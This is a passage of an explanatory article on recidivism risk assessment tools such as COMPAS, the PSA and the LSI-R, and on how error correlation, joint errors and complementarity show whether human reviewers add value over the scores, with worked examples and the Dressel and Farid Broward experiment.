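# Do humans and risk assessment tools make the same mistakes? The evidence from recidivism prediction

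## Risk assessment tools and the people who review them

A risk assessment tool is a formula or checklist that uses facts about a person to score their chance of reoffending or missing court. Courts, parole boards and probation services across the United States use these tools, but a human makes the decision and may depart from the score. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape*, a state-by-state compilation from the US Department of Justice, covers the tools' use at six points: release before trial, jail, prison, discretionary release from prison, parole supervision and probation. In some states judges also receive a score at sentencing.

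Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, that most risk assessment tools use older statistical methods, typically a weighted sum of a few facts. They could identify only one machine-learning system in use, at the Pennsylvania parole board.

### Three tools

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool from Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias* counted 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from records. The company does not disclose the exact calculation, but Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) lists the main ingredients of the score for general reoffending: criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency.

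The software adds up the weighted answers and ranks the total against a norm group of other offenders to produce a score from 1 to 10. A score of 4 means about 30% of the norm group scored lower and 60% scored higher. It does not mean a 40% chance of reoffending. Each agency chooses its norm group (men on probation, for example, or women in jail), so the same answers can produce different scores at different agencies. By convention, scores of 1 to 4 are low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

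COMPAS has a separate scale for violent reoffending, and some of its scores look odd to the staff who read them. Northpointe describes a hypothetical 51-year-old man with five arrests for violent or weapons offences, the first at age 33, who scores 3. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8. The formula leaves out the current offence because Northpointe found that it did not help predict violence in general.

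The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) serves a single decision, release before trial. The foundation Arnold Ventures created it in 2013, and its formula is public. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, from the initiative that supports courts in using the tool, lists the nine factors:

- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- a pending charge at the time of arrest
- a prior misdemeanour conviction
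- a prior felony conviction
- a prior violent conviction
- a failure to appear in court in the past two years
- an older failure to appear
- a prior sentence to incarceration

Three predictions use different subsets of these factors. The score for failure to appear uses four factors and the score for a new arrest uses seven, and both scores range from 1 to 6. The third prediction, for a new violent arrest, is only a flag, either present or absent. Each jurisdiction then writes its own table matching scores to conditions of release.

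APPR reports that the developers started with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions but could use only about half. In the other cases, the court had detained the person or the data were incomplete. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. This problem, called selective labels, affects judges' records as much as the tools.

The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) is older and is based on an interview. The Canadian psychologists Don Andrews and James Bonta developed the first version in the early 1980s. According to Vose, Cullen and Smith, in *The Empirical Status of the Level of Service Inventory*, a trained officer interviews the person for 45 minutes to an hour, then scores 54 items in ten areas of life: criminal history, education and employment, finances, family, accommodation, leisure, companions, alcohol and drugs, emotional health, and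 attitudes. Each unfavourable answer adds a point. A total of 13 or less is low risk and 41 or more is high, with three bands between. Some items are yes-or-no facts, while others ask the officer to rate how satisfactory a situation is from 0 to 3. Human judgement therefore enters the LSI-R score before anyone reviews it, far more than it enters a PSA score.

The three tools are used in different parts of the criminal justice system. In July 2026, APPR's *Implementing the PSA* listed four states that use the PSA statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and many counties, including Los Angeles, Cook County in Illinois and Harris County in Texas. Three of the listed counties started using it in 2026. The LSI-R is used mainly in probation, parole and prisons. In March 2026, its publisher, MHS, still offered it on the product page *LSI-R* but advised buyers to consider its successor,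 the LS/CMI, which condenses the LSI-R's 54 items into 43.

Documents on the use of COMPAS are older. Broward County, Florida, used it in 2013 and 2014 in decisions about release before trial. The New York State Division of Criminal Justice Services tested it on 16,303 people who entered probation in 2009. Michigan's *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) covers its use in presentence reports. The *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019), from the vendor, equivant, still described modules for every stage from pretrial to parole.

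### The officials and what they know

Before trial, the reviewer is a judge or magistrate, who usually has only a few minutes for each case (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021, *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*). The judge hears things that no PSA factor records. Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* mentions the arguments of prosecution and defence and the person's circumstances. A sentencing judge has more time and a presentence report. A parole board typically has the prison file and often the prisoner's own account. A probation officer meets the person repeatedly and may have conducted the LSI-R interview.

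Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as f(X), a function of the recorded facts X alone, and the human's prediction as g(X, U, ε). U stands for relevant facts outside the data, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse. This private information is the main argument for human review. The main argument against human review is ε, which stands for noise, such as the judge's fatigue or aspects of a defendant's manner that have no bearing on risk.

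People may use only part of the information available to them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment by Dhami and Ayton (2001) on bail decisions, in which a simple rule with only two factors best described the choices of about three quarters of the participants. A judge's access to a long file is therefore weak evidence that the judge has weighed its contents.

Judges also consider retribution and deterrence as well as risk when they sentence people, so a judge who jails a person with a low risk score may fully agree that the person is unlikely to reoffend. In some places, the law allows judges deciding on pretrial release to consider only the risk of flight or a new arrest, which makes those decisions closer to predictions.

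In its guide, Northpointe, which makes one of the tools, tells agencies to expect staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances "which the computer is not sensitive to". Staff should record a reason when they override it. The guide gives no evidence that staff override the right cases.

### From a score to an error

A prediction can be judged wrong only against a target, meaning a particular outcome within a particular period. For the COMPAS general score, the target is a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. For the PSA, it is a missed hearing or a new arrest before the case ends. Studies of the LSI have variously used rearrest, reconviction and return to prison. Broward County used the two-year COMPAS score for decisions about release before trial, although those decisions concern a different and usually shorter period. All these targets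 are records, which can differ systematically from what people did (label bias).

The second requirement is a cut-off, the score at which the prediction changes from "unlikely" to "likely". In a hypothetical example, a court releases 100 defendants, and researchers follow them for two years and count any new arrest as reoffending.

| Score | Defendants | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
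| Low (1–4) | 50 | 8 | 42 |
| Medium (5–7) | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| High (8–10) | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 70 |

The base rate, the share who reoffend, is 30%. If a score of 5 or more counts as a prediction of reoffending, the tool flags 50 people, 28 of whom do not reoffend (false positives). Another 8 people score below 5 but do reoffend (false negatives), for a total of 36 errors. Raising the cut-off to 8 reduces false positives to 8 and total errors to 26, but false negatives rise to 18, so the tool misses most of the people who reoffend.

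The choice of cut-off depends on how bad it is to detain someone needlessly compared with releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime, which statistics alone can't settle. Agencies weigh these harms differently. The Colorado Department of Public Safety (2008) noted that the state's probation service and prison department used different score bands for the same LSI.

The example also shows why plain accuracy is misleading. A rule that predicts that nobody will reoffend is useless, yet it makes 30 errors, fewer than the tool with its cut-off at 5. This effect gets stronger as the base rate falls. According to Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, typically 1% to 3% of people released before trial, or fewer, are arrested for a new violent crime, so predicting that nobody will be arrested for one would be right at least 97% of the time.

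Researchers therefore prefer a measure that needs no cut-off. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table contains 30 × 70 = 2,100 such pairs. The reoffender is in the higher band in 1,164 of them. In another 632, both people are in the same band, and these ties count as half. The AUC is (1,164 + 316) / 2,100, or about 0.70.

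The real figures resemble the invented ones. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* matched the Broward scores of 7,214 people to later arrests, treating medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending. Of the 3,963 people with no new arrest on record, 1,282 (32%) were false positives. Of the 3,251 who reoffended, 1,216 (37%) were false negatives. In total, 2,498 predictions (35%) were wrong. The 61% figure that ProPublica put forward is a different measure, the share of flagged people who did reoffend.

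The rates of both kinds of error differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who did, it gave low scores to 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin cite several later studies that call this analysis flawed and its conclusions misleading. Part of the dispute is mathematical, because when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot in general have both equal error rates and equal reoffending rates among the people it flags. In practice, the errors a reviewer should look for differ between groups.

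### How accurate the tools are

The main source on pretrial tools is *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021), a systematic review of 11 studies of six tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. For sentencing tools, they cite a review by Fazel and colleagues (2022), with AUCs from 0.42 to 0.82 overall and from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. The narrower range is more trustworthy because small samples tend to produce extreme values in both directions.

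| Tool | AUC or equivalent | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS | 0.64–0.73 | Desmarais and colleagues |
| COMPAS, seven outcome studies | 0.65–0.74 | Northpointe |
| COMPAS, Broward County | 0.64–0.66 | ProPublica |
| LSI-R, four studies | 0.64–0.69 | Northpointe, a competitor |

Researchers and developers describe similar AUC values differently. Desmarais and colleagues call the pretrial results good to excellent, whereas Northpointe itself describes values of 0.65 to 0.69 as modest to moderate. At an AUC of 0.70, a tool ranks about three pairs in ten in the wrong order.

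Accuracy also varies from place to place. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) found that the PSA had fair validity for new arrests in the South Dakota county but poor validity for failure to appear. Both scores worked better for white people than for Native Americans. By contrast, APPR reports that in Fulton County, Georgia, each extra point on the failure-to-appear scale was associated with 34% higher odds of a missed hearing.

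These results are modest, but the alternative is a human forecast, and the older literature finds fairly consistently that statistical prediction matches or outdoes unaided judgement. The psychologist Paul Meehl argued this in 1954, and Grove and colleagues (2000) reached the same conclusion on average in a meta-analysis of 136 studies of human behaviour, which Vose and colleagues summarise. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin argue that the finding still applies to criminal justice.

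An average like this doesn't show how many of the same cases the tool and people both get wrong, and the value of human review depends on that overlap. COMPAS misclassified about 2,500 people in the Broward data. A judge who reads the scores can help those people only by judging their cases correctly. If the judge makes mistakes about the same defendants, perhaps because both judge and tool rely on age and criminal record, review won't correct the errors, however accurate the judge is about everyone else.

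## How to measure whether two decision-makers err together

To measure the overlap, researchers need the tool's prediction, the human's prediction and the recorded outcome for the same people. The human has to predict without seeing the tool's score, because they might otherwise copy it. Each case then falls into one of four groups: both right, only the tool right, only the human right, or both wrong (a joint error).

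### Counting joint errors

Suppose a tool and a human predict the outcomes of the same 1,000 cases, and each gets 70% right. Each makes 300 errors, but these totals don't show how many errors they share. They could be wrong about the same 300 people or about 600 different people.

If the errors are independent, the human is wrong about 30% of the cases that the tool gets wrong, the same rate as everywhere else. That makes 90 joint errors. The error correlation measures how far real predictions depart from this. It is the correlation between two yes/no variables, "the human is wrong" and "the tool is wrong". It is zero for independent errors and 1 when the two make exactly the same ones. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, a theoretical paper on combining human and machine judgements, give the formula that connects it to the number of joint errors.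 Here e_H is the human's error rate and e_M the tool's:

share both wrong = e_H × e_M + correlation × √(e_H(1 − e_H) × e_M(1 − e_M))

The first term is the share of cases both would get wrong if their errors were independent, and the second is the excess due to correlation. With a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.153, or 153 joint errors in 1,000 cases.

| | Independent errors | Error correlation of 0.3 |
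|---|---|---|
| Both right | 490 | 553 |
| Only the tool right | 210 | 147 |
| Only the human right | 210 | 147 |
| Both wrong | 90 | 153 |

The human and the tool are each still 70% accurate, but the human is now a weaker check. With a correlation of 0.3, the human opposes the tool on 147 of its 300 mistakes, just under half, compared with 210 when their errors are independent. The human also opposes the tool on 147 of its 700 correct calls. If the human overrules the tool whenever they disagree, review fixes 147 errors and creates 147 new ones.

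Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the cases that only the human gets right the "opportunity" and the cases that only the machine gets right the "risk". They show that even a perfect referee, who picked the correct side in every disagreement, could beat the better party's accuracy by no more than the smaller group's share of all cases. The referee could not correct joint errors, because neither party gave the right answer. In the example, the referee would reach 84.7% accuracy, compared with 91% if the errors were independent.

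Shi and colleagues also filled in the table with real data, though not about crime. They compared people with AI models on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether a software agent's plan was dangerous. Committees of three people got 62.5% right and one of the models got 65.3% right. The committees and that model were both wrong on 22% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, they would both have been wrong on 13%.

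The four counts give more information than the correlation alone, which can be hard to compare between studies because its possible range depends on the error rates. When the human and the tool are each wrong 30% of the time, the correlation can range from −0.43 (no joint errors) to 1. If the human is wrong 40% of the time and the tool 30%, it cannot exceed 0.80, even if the human repeats all of the tool's mistakes.

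### Agreement and luck

Studies of reoffending usually record the outcome as yes or no. If both predictions are wrong, they must be the same prediction, and the same is true if both are right. The errors therefore coincide exactly when two mistaken predictions agree, and every disagreement has one party right and one wrong. (With three or more possible answers, two people can be wrong in different ways.) Guo and colleagues write the link as:

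share who disagree = e_H + e_M − 2 × share both wrong

Anyone who knows two decision-makers' error rates and how often they agree can calculate the correlation between their errors without looking at individual cases. If each is 70% accurate and they agree on 80% of cases, both err on 20% of cases and the correlation is 0.52. Error correlation is a measure of agreement corrected for accuracy, so it provides no additional evidence about how either decision-maker reasons.

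Independence is a strange standard for judging whether people and tools err together. Two predictors who are each 70% accurate would agree on only 58% of cases if their errors were independent, compared with 50% for two coin flips. People and tools that both respond to age and criminal record will usually agree more often than independence implies, so a positive error correlation is not surprising in itself.

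Chance raises the correlation further. Suppose 750 people each have a 20% chance of reoffending and 250 each have a 60% chance, and luck, such as a job offer or a meeting with an old associate, determines which of them do. An ideal predictor knows which group each person belongs to and predicts reoffending only for the 250. It still makes 250 errors, because 150 people in the larger group reoffend and 100 in the smaller group do not. A second ideal predictor, working independently, makes the same 250 errors. Their error correlation is 1, although neither is biased or has missed anything it could have known.

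Real predictors also depart from the ideal call. Suppose each of the two does so in 10% of cases, at random and independently of the other. Each then makes 300 errors, and 210 of them are joint. The error correlation is 0.57 even though the departures are independent, because both predictors will usually be wrong about a person who had a 20% chance of reoffending and did reoffend.

A high error correlation is therefore poor evidence that a judge and a tool share a prejudice. It is easier to interpret alongside another error correlation from the same cases. Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.41 between people and AI models, and 0.60 between two AI models answering the same questions. Hard questions could have raised both figures, so the gap between them is more informative than either one alone.

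### Independent errors and added information

A low error correlation does not make someone a useful reviewer either. If a coin toss replaced the human, with heads for high risk and tails for low, it would be wrong half the time whether the tool was right or wrong, so its errors would be independent of the tool's. On average, the coin would disagree with the tool on 150 of the tool's 300 errors, slightly more than the human in the table. But it would also disagree on 350 of the tool's 700 correct calls, so its disagreements would not help identify the tool's errors.

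Random noise causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a reviewer copies the tool's predictions but reverses one in five at random. The error correlation falls from 1 to 0.57, although the reviewer has added only noise. Judges who are inconsistent from day to day can look more independent of a tool for the same reason.

The useful test is whether the human's view predicts the outcome among people with the same score. The 1,000 cases can pass this test even with an error correlation of 0.3. The counts of errors are compatible with many patterns of reoffending. In one of them, 300 people reoffend as follows:

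| Tool's call | Human's call | People | Reoffended | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | High risk | 155 | 102 | 66% |
| High risk | Low risk | 147 | 49 | 33% |
| Low risk | High risk | 147 | 49 | 33% |
| Low risk | Low risk | 551 | 100 | 18% |

Half of the people whom the tool rates high risk reoffend. When the human agrees with the tool's rating, 66% reoffend, and when the human disagrees, 33% do. This human shares far more errors with the tool than would be expected by chance, but also knows something about risk that is not reflected in the tool's rating.

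The next table compares the human with the other reviewers described above, including the predictor who randomly departs from the ideal call. In each case, half of the people flagged by the tool reoffend.

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Error correlation with the tool | Reoffending among flagged people if the reviewer agrees | If the reviewer disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
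| Distracted copyist | 62% | 0.57 | 50% | 50% |
| Ideal predictor with random slips | 70% | 0.57 | 59% | 30% |
| Human in the example | 70% | 0.30 | 66% | 33% |

The copyist and the slipping predictor have the same error correlation, but only the predictor is worth consulting. The coin is useless, even though it has the lowest correlation of all.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turn this idea into a general measure. They define the value of a piece of information as the most it could reduce expected loss if used perfectly. Its marginal value is the further reduction it offers someone who already has other information. They apply the measure to what a machine adds for a human, but a court that wants to judge its review process needs to measure what the human adds to the score.

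Suppose the loss in the example is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with reoffending counted as 1 and not reoffending as 0. Forecasting the base rate of 30% for everyone gives an average loss of 0.210. Forecasting 50% and 21% for the tool's two groups reduces it to 0.193. Adding the human's view splits people into the groups in the table above and reduces the loss to 0.182, whereas adding the coin instead would leave it at 0.193.

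The test has to hold the full score constant, because a high/low label omits some of the score's information. COMPAS scores of 5 and 10 both count as predictions of reoffending in ProPublica's analysis. A reviewer who thought the 10s were dangerous and the 5s safe would seem to add information about the flagged group, but would only be repeating the score. Amin and colleagues describe a method by Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) that extends this approach by finding groups of cases that one party cannot tell apart, then using the other party's predictions to separate them. For a nine-factor tool, such a group could be defendants with the same answers on all nine factors.

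### When the human and the tool disagree

Even a reviewer with private information must decide whom to believe. In the example's 294 disagreements, the human and the tool are each right 147 times, so the disagreement alone gives no reason to prefer either. Guo and colleagues show that settling disagreements with a coin toss produces an accuracy exactly halfway between those of the two parties, whatever the error correlation, so it can never be more accurate than the better one.

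A court can use disagreements between human and tool to improve its predictions. In the example, only a third of the people in each disagreement group reoffend, whether it was the human or the tool that predicted reoffending. A court that predicted reoffending only when both did would be right in 196 of the 294 disagreements, and its overall accuracy would rise from 70% to 74.9%. However, it would identify only 102 of the 300 people who reoffend, whereas the tool alone identifies 151. An agency that worries more about missed reoffenders than about needless detention might well reject this rule.

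Confidence may also help decide how much weight to give each party, since a reviewer may be nearly certain about one defendant and almost guessing about another. In the model that Guo and colleagues use, the best rule gives more weight to the more confident party, as long as that party is more confident when right than when wrong. They tested this on image-recognition data, using pairs of humans and models whose errors had a fairly low correlation. Weighting by confidence averaged 82.3% accuracy, compared with 78.4% for always following the model.

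Shi and colleagues had less success on their safety questions. A perfect referee would have gained 12.7 percentage points over the AI model alone. They tested confidence-based rules in 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure, adjustment method and human–model pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination in hindsight, the average result was 0.3 points worse than the better single source. People and models had different strengths, but the rules did not reliably select the right one.

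Further facts can settle a disagreement in a way that labels and confidence cannot. For example, a judge may disagree with a PSA score because the prosecutor dropped the pending charge that morning. That claim concerns a specific input that is now out of date, so it is much easier to check than a general impression that the defendant seems safer than the score suggests.

### Averaging numerical forecasts

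Officials could also give a percentage instead of a label, and a court could average it with the tool's percentage. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much such an average gains when errors overlap. They concentrated on errors that follow a joint normal distribution (each set of errors forms a bell curve). The simplest version assumes that all forecasts are unbiased and equally accurate and that every pair has the same error correlation, r. In that case, k forecasts are worth

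k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent ones. The formula follows from the variance, the average squared size of the errors. Averaging n independent forecasts divides the variance by n. Averaging k correlated forecasts multiplies it by (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. Setting the two results equal and solving for n gives the formula.

| Number of forecasts | Worth if r = 0 | Worth if r = 0.3 | Worth if r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
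| 2 | 2 | 1.54 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.27 | 1.47 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.99 | 1.61 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.33 | 1.67 |

If forecasters' errors correlate at r, their combined forecasts never provide more information than 1/r independent ones, however many a court collects. For example, five parole board members who read the same file and whose errors correlate at 0.6 provide about as much information as one and a half independent members. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, describe what another correlated expert adds as "usually very little". A similar rule holds for probability forecasts. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) reports that many copies of the same expert are no more accurate than one, while many independent experts approach perfect information.

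Averaging the forecasts of one human and one tool can still be worthwhile. If the two are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, averaging reduces the typical error by about 19%. This correlation is between the sizes of numerical errors, so it is not interchangeable with the yes/no error correlation used earlier.

When the human and the tool differ in accuracy, the best weights for averaging their forecasts depend on the size of that difference and on the correlation between their errors. If the human's typical error is 25% larger than the tool's and the correlation is 0.3, the human should get about a third of the weight. If the correlation is 0.8, the best weight for the human is exactly zero. The human's forecast may still be quite accurate by itself, but averaging it with the tool's would not improve on the tool's forecast alone.

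### Counting the same record twice

An average with well-chosen weights accounts for the evidence that two sources share. People often treat the sources as independent even when they rest partly on the same evidence. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect and cite several experiments in which people did it.

The mistake is easy to follow in odds. Odds of 1 to 4 mean one chance for and four against, or a probability of 20%. Each piece of independent evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common that evidence is among people with the condition as among people without it.

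Amin and colleagues consider a disease that affects one person in 1,000, so the starting odds are 1 to 999. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of sick people and 1% of healthy people, a likelihood ratio of 70. One flag raises the odds to 70 to 999, or a 6.5% chance that the patient is sick. If the two use different evidence and both flag the patient, the odds rise to 4,900 to 999, or an 83.1% chance.

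Now suppose the doctor and the system look at the same X-ray and always react to it the same way. The second flag adds no information, so the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats it as independent confirmation will put the chance at 83.1%.

Criminal records create the same problem. Suppose 30% of defendants reoffend, which is odds of 3 to 7, and a long record is twice as common among those who reoffend as among those who don't. A judge who reads a long record should raise the odds to 6 to 7, or 46%. The judge then sees a high score that the tool calculated from that record and doubles the odds again, to 12 to 7, or 63%. The judge now thinks the defendant will probably reoffend, even though the score added no new information.

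Judges have ample opportunity to make this mistake because seven of the nine PSA factors come from the defendant's history with the courts, which judges generally see themselves. The mistake can also favour the defendant, since a judge can count a clean record twice.

Correlation neglect differs from a shared error because it arises only when the judge combines their own view of the defendant with the tool's as if the two were independent. Each view may be reasonable on its own. Researchers therefore can't detect correlation neglect from unaided predictions and have to observe what people do after they see the score.

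### Conditions for complementarity

Complementarity means that a human and a tool together perform better than either does alone. Several theoretical papers from 2026 set out when this is possible, and their conditions differ because they are based on different assumptions.

Guo and colleagues present the simplest condition for complementarity, which is that the correlation between the two parties' errors must be below a threshold. In their model, human and machine each receive a noisy signal about a yes/no question. The noise follows a bell curve, and stronger signals produce more confidence. Any rule may combine their answers and confidence levels, but they may not discuss the question and arrive at a new answer. For two equally accurate parties, Guo and colleagues put the threshold at roughly their accuracy, so two parties who are each 80% accurate would need a correlation below 0.8.

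That rule of thumb does not match the paper's own formula. For two parties with the same accuracy a, the formula gives a correlation threshold of a²/(1 − a). At 50% accuracy the threshold is 0.5, which agrees with the rule of thumb. At 70% it is 1.63, which sets no limit because a correlation cannot exceed 1. The paper also states that nearly perfect parties need a correlation close to zero, but the formula's threshold rises with accuracy. A footnote restricts the formula to accuracy near chance, so the formula offers no dependable threshold for tools that are right about 65% or 70% of the time.

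If the error correlation in the 1,000 cases rises to 0.8, above the supposed threshold of 0.7, the two parties still disagree on 84 of them. If, as before, a third of the people in each disagreement group reoffend, predicting no reoffending in all 84 cases is right 56 times, whereas following either party is right 42 times. Accuracy therefore rises from 70% to 71.4%. This small gain is possible because most people in the disagreement groups do not reoffend, which gives the court a reason to predict no reoffending when the two parties disagree.

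The claim's general direction has some empirical support. In 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition model, Guo and colleagues found an average gain of 4.2 percentage points when the error correlation was below their threshold. Above it, the gain was 0.3 points, which could have been chance. However, the task had 16 possible answers, so it was unlike predicting reoffending.

Amin and colleagues start from shared evidence rather than shared errors. In their model, there are many equally informative clues about a numerical outcome. The human and the tool each average some of these clues, and the overlap is the share of the tool's clues that the human already has. A perfectly rational human gains from the tool unless the overlap is complete, because they can separate the new information from what they already have.

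If the human neglects the overlap, the tool always helps when less than half of its clues are familiar to the human. When more than half are familiar, a weak tool makes the human's predictions worse, because double counting does more harm than the new clues do good. Complementarity is impossible when the share of familiar clues exceeds a second, higher limit, which depends on how informative the human's knowledge is relative to the base rate. That limit is 75% when the two are equally informative.

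Suppose the human already has 67% of the tool's clues. Using the human and the tool together is then the best option only if the tool's precision (the inverse of its error variance) is between 0.68 and 1.10 times the human's. Below that range the tool doesn't help, and above it the court would do better to use the tool alone.

The table of joint errors cannot show whether a judge and a tool rely on the same facts, because it looks the same when different facts lead them to the same decision. Finding out would require knowing which facts the judge actually uses. If most people decide on the basis of two factors, as in the bail experiment by Dhami and Ayton, the judge and the tool could have few facts in common even when the judge has the whole file.

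The model also leaves out consistency, one of the main attractions of risk assessment tools. In the model, the human and the tool both average their clues without mistakes, so a tool with no new clues has no value. A real tool may help even without new clues, by weighing the same criminal record more consistently than a tired judge does.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, also consider that users may not know how good a tool is. They compare the combination of human and tool with the human alone, so their conditions can hold even when the tool by itself would do better than the combination. They assume numerical forecasts with bell-shaped errors, although they extend part of the analysis to other distributions.

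If the human knows exactly how both forecasts relate to the outcome, any information in the tool that the human lacks is enough for an improvement, even when the errors are positively correlated. The 1,000 cases are a yes/no version of this situation. A court with those counts could calculate reoffending rates of 66%, 33% and 18% and use them directly.

The condition is much stricter when the human knows only the tool's minimum covariance with the outcome. An improvement is then certain if the errors of human and tool are independent or negatively correlated. If the errors are positively correlated, their covariance (their correlation multiplied by their typical sizes) must be less than the tool's minimum covariance with the outcome multiplied by the share of the human forecast's variance that is noise. For example, if the human's forecast has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, 75% of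 its variance is noise, so the error covariance must be less than 75% of the tool's minimum covariance with the outcome. This limit falls as the human's forecast becomes more accurate.

Byun and Wilder measured the correlation between people's errors and those of GPT-5, a general-purpose AI model. On questions from a public forecasting benchmark, the correlation was 0.96, and their cautious method of combining the forecasts did not visibly improve on a recalibrated human forecast. When people and GPT-5 predicted the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22, and combining the predictions reduced the squared error by about 3%.

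A court that adopts a tool without local testing is closer to the uncertain case, since accuracy can differ from county to county, as it did for the PSA in Pennington County. Amin and colleagues also cite a result by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) that, without data on how the two parties' predictions are related, no method can guarantee a combined prediction better than each party's own, except under restrictive conditions. To collect such data, a court would have to record the judge's own prediction before showing the judge the score, because the score and the final decision alone are not enough to fill in the table.

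## Experiments in which people predict without seeing the score

Researchers can collect unaided predictions by giving people descriptions of past defendants whose scores and outcomes are on record. Much of this evidence comes from one sample of 1,000 Broward County defendants, which several teams have analysed. The first team wanted to know whether COMPAS was more accurate than untrained people, but its figures also show how often both were wrong about the same defendants.

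### Four hundred people and COMPAS

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, drew 1,000 defendants at random from the 7,214 in ProPublica's data. They wrote a short description of each defendant's sex, age, current charge and its seriousness, and number of earlier adult and juvenile offences. They recruited 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read 50 descriptions and predicted whether each person would commit another crime within two years, answering yes or no. Twenty people judged each defendant, and none of them saw the COMPAS score.

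Participants were right 62.1% of the time on average. Bansak (2018), in *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, reanalysed the answers and found that participants' accuracy ranged from 38% to 80%. COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time, with scores of 5 or more counted as predictions of reoffending. Since 48% of these defendants reoffended, predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 52% of the time.

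Dressel and Farid also took the majority answer of the 20 people who had judged each defendant, which raised accuracy to 67.0%. Pooling helps because the other 19 participants can outvote one person's mistake. A second group, who were also told each defendant's race, reached 66.5% by the same method.

Dartmouth College's announcement of the results, *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), treated the survey takers' 67% accuracy and the software's 65.2% as statistically the same. In it, Dressel said that the findings, together with earlier work on fairness, "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of predicting recidivism".

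Researchers who work on risk assessment objected. In Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), Dressel said she had found no research proving that algorithms predict better than humans. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues replied in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that research on the question goes back to the 1920s and includes several meta-analyses. Some of these researchers had spent much of their careers developing and studying risk assessment, but they stated that none of the group had ties to COMPAS or its maker.

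They also pointed out that COMPAS was more accurate than the individual participants. Dressel and Farid took the median accuracy in each set of 50 descriptions and averaged these medians, which gave 62.8%. The difference from COMPAS's 65.2% was just large enough to be statistically significant (p = 0.045). This comparison is closer to what happens in court, because a defendant normally faces one judge rather than the majority view of 20 people.

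### How far the errors overlapped

Dartmouth's announcement also says that participants and COMPAS agreed on 69.2% of the defendants. If this refers to the participants' majority vote, it completes the joint table of correct and incorrect predictions. The numbers that follow are calculated from the three published figures.

The majority made 330 errors and COMPAS made 348, for a total of 678. They disagreed on 308 defendants, and exactly one of them was wrong each time. The other 370 errors came from defendants both got wrong, at two errors per defendant, so both were wrong on 185 defendants.

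In *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) went back to the individual answers and counted the four groups directly.

| | Arithmetic from Dressel and Farid | Counted by Tan and colleagues | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50.7% | 49.0% | 43.7% |
| Only COMPAS right | 14.5% | 16.2% | 21.5% |
| Only the participants right | 16.3% | 15.9% | 23.3% |
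| Both wrong | 18.5% | 18.9% | 11.5% |
| Error correlation | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0 |

The last column uses the accuracies of 67.0% and 65.2%. The error correlations are also calculated values. The first two columns come from the same experiment, so their similarity is a check on the calculation rather than a separate finding.

The counts by Tan and colleagues imply that the participants were right 64.9% of the time, which is below both the 67.0% that Dressel and Farid reported and the 66% in Tan and colleagues' own table of accuracies. Part of the gap may come from how Tan and colleagues treated ties. They counted a defendant as high risk if at least 10 of the 20 participants predicted reoffending, so a tied vote became a prediction of reoffending.

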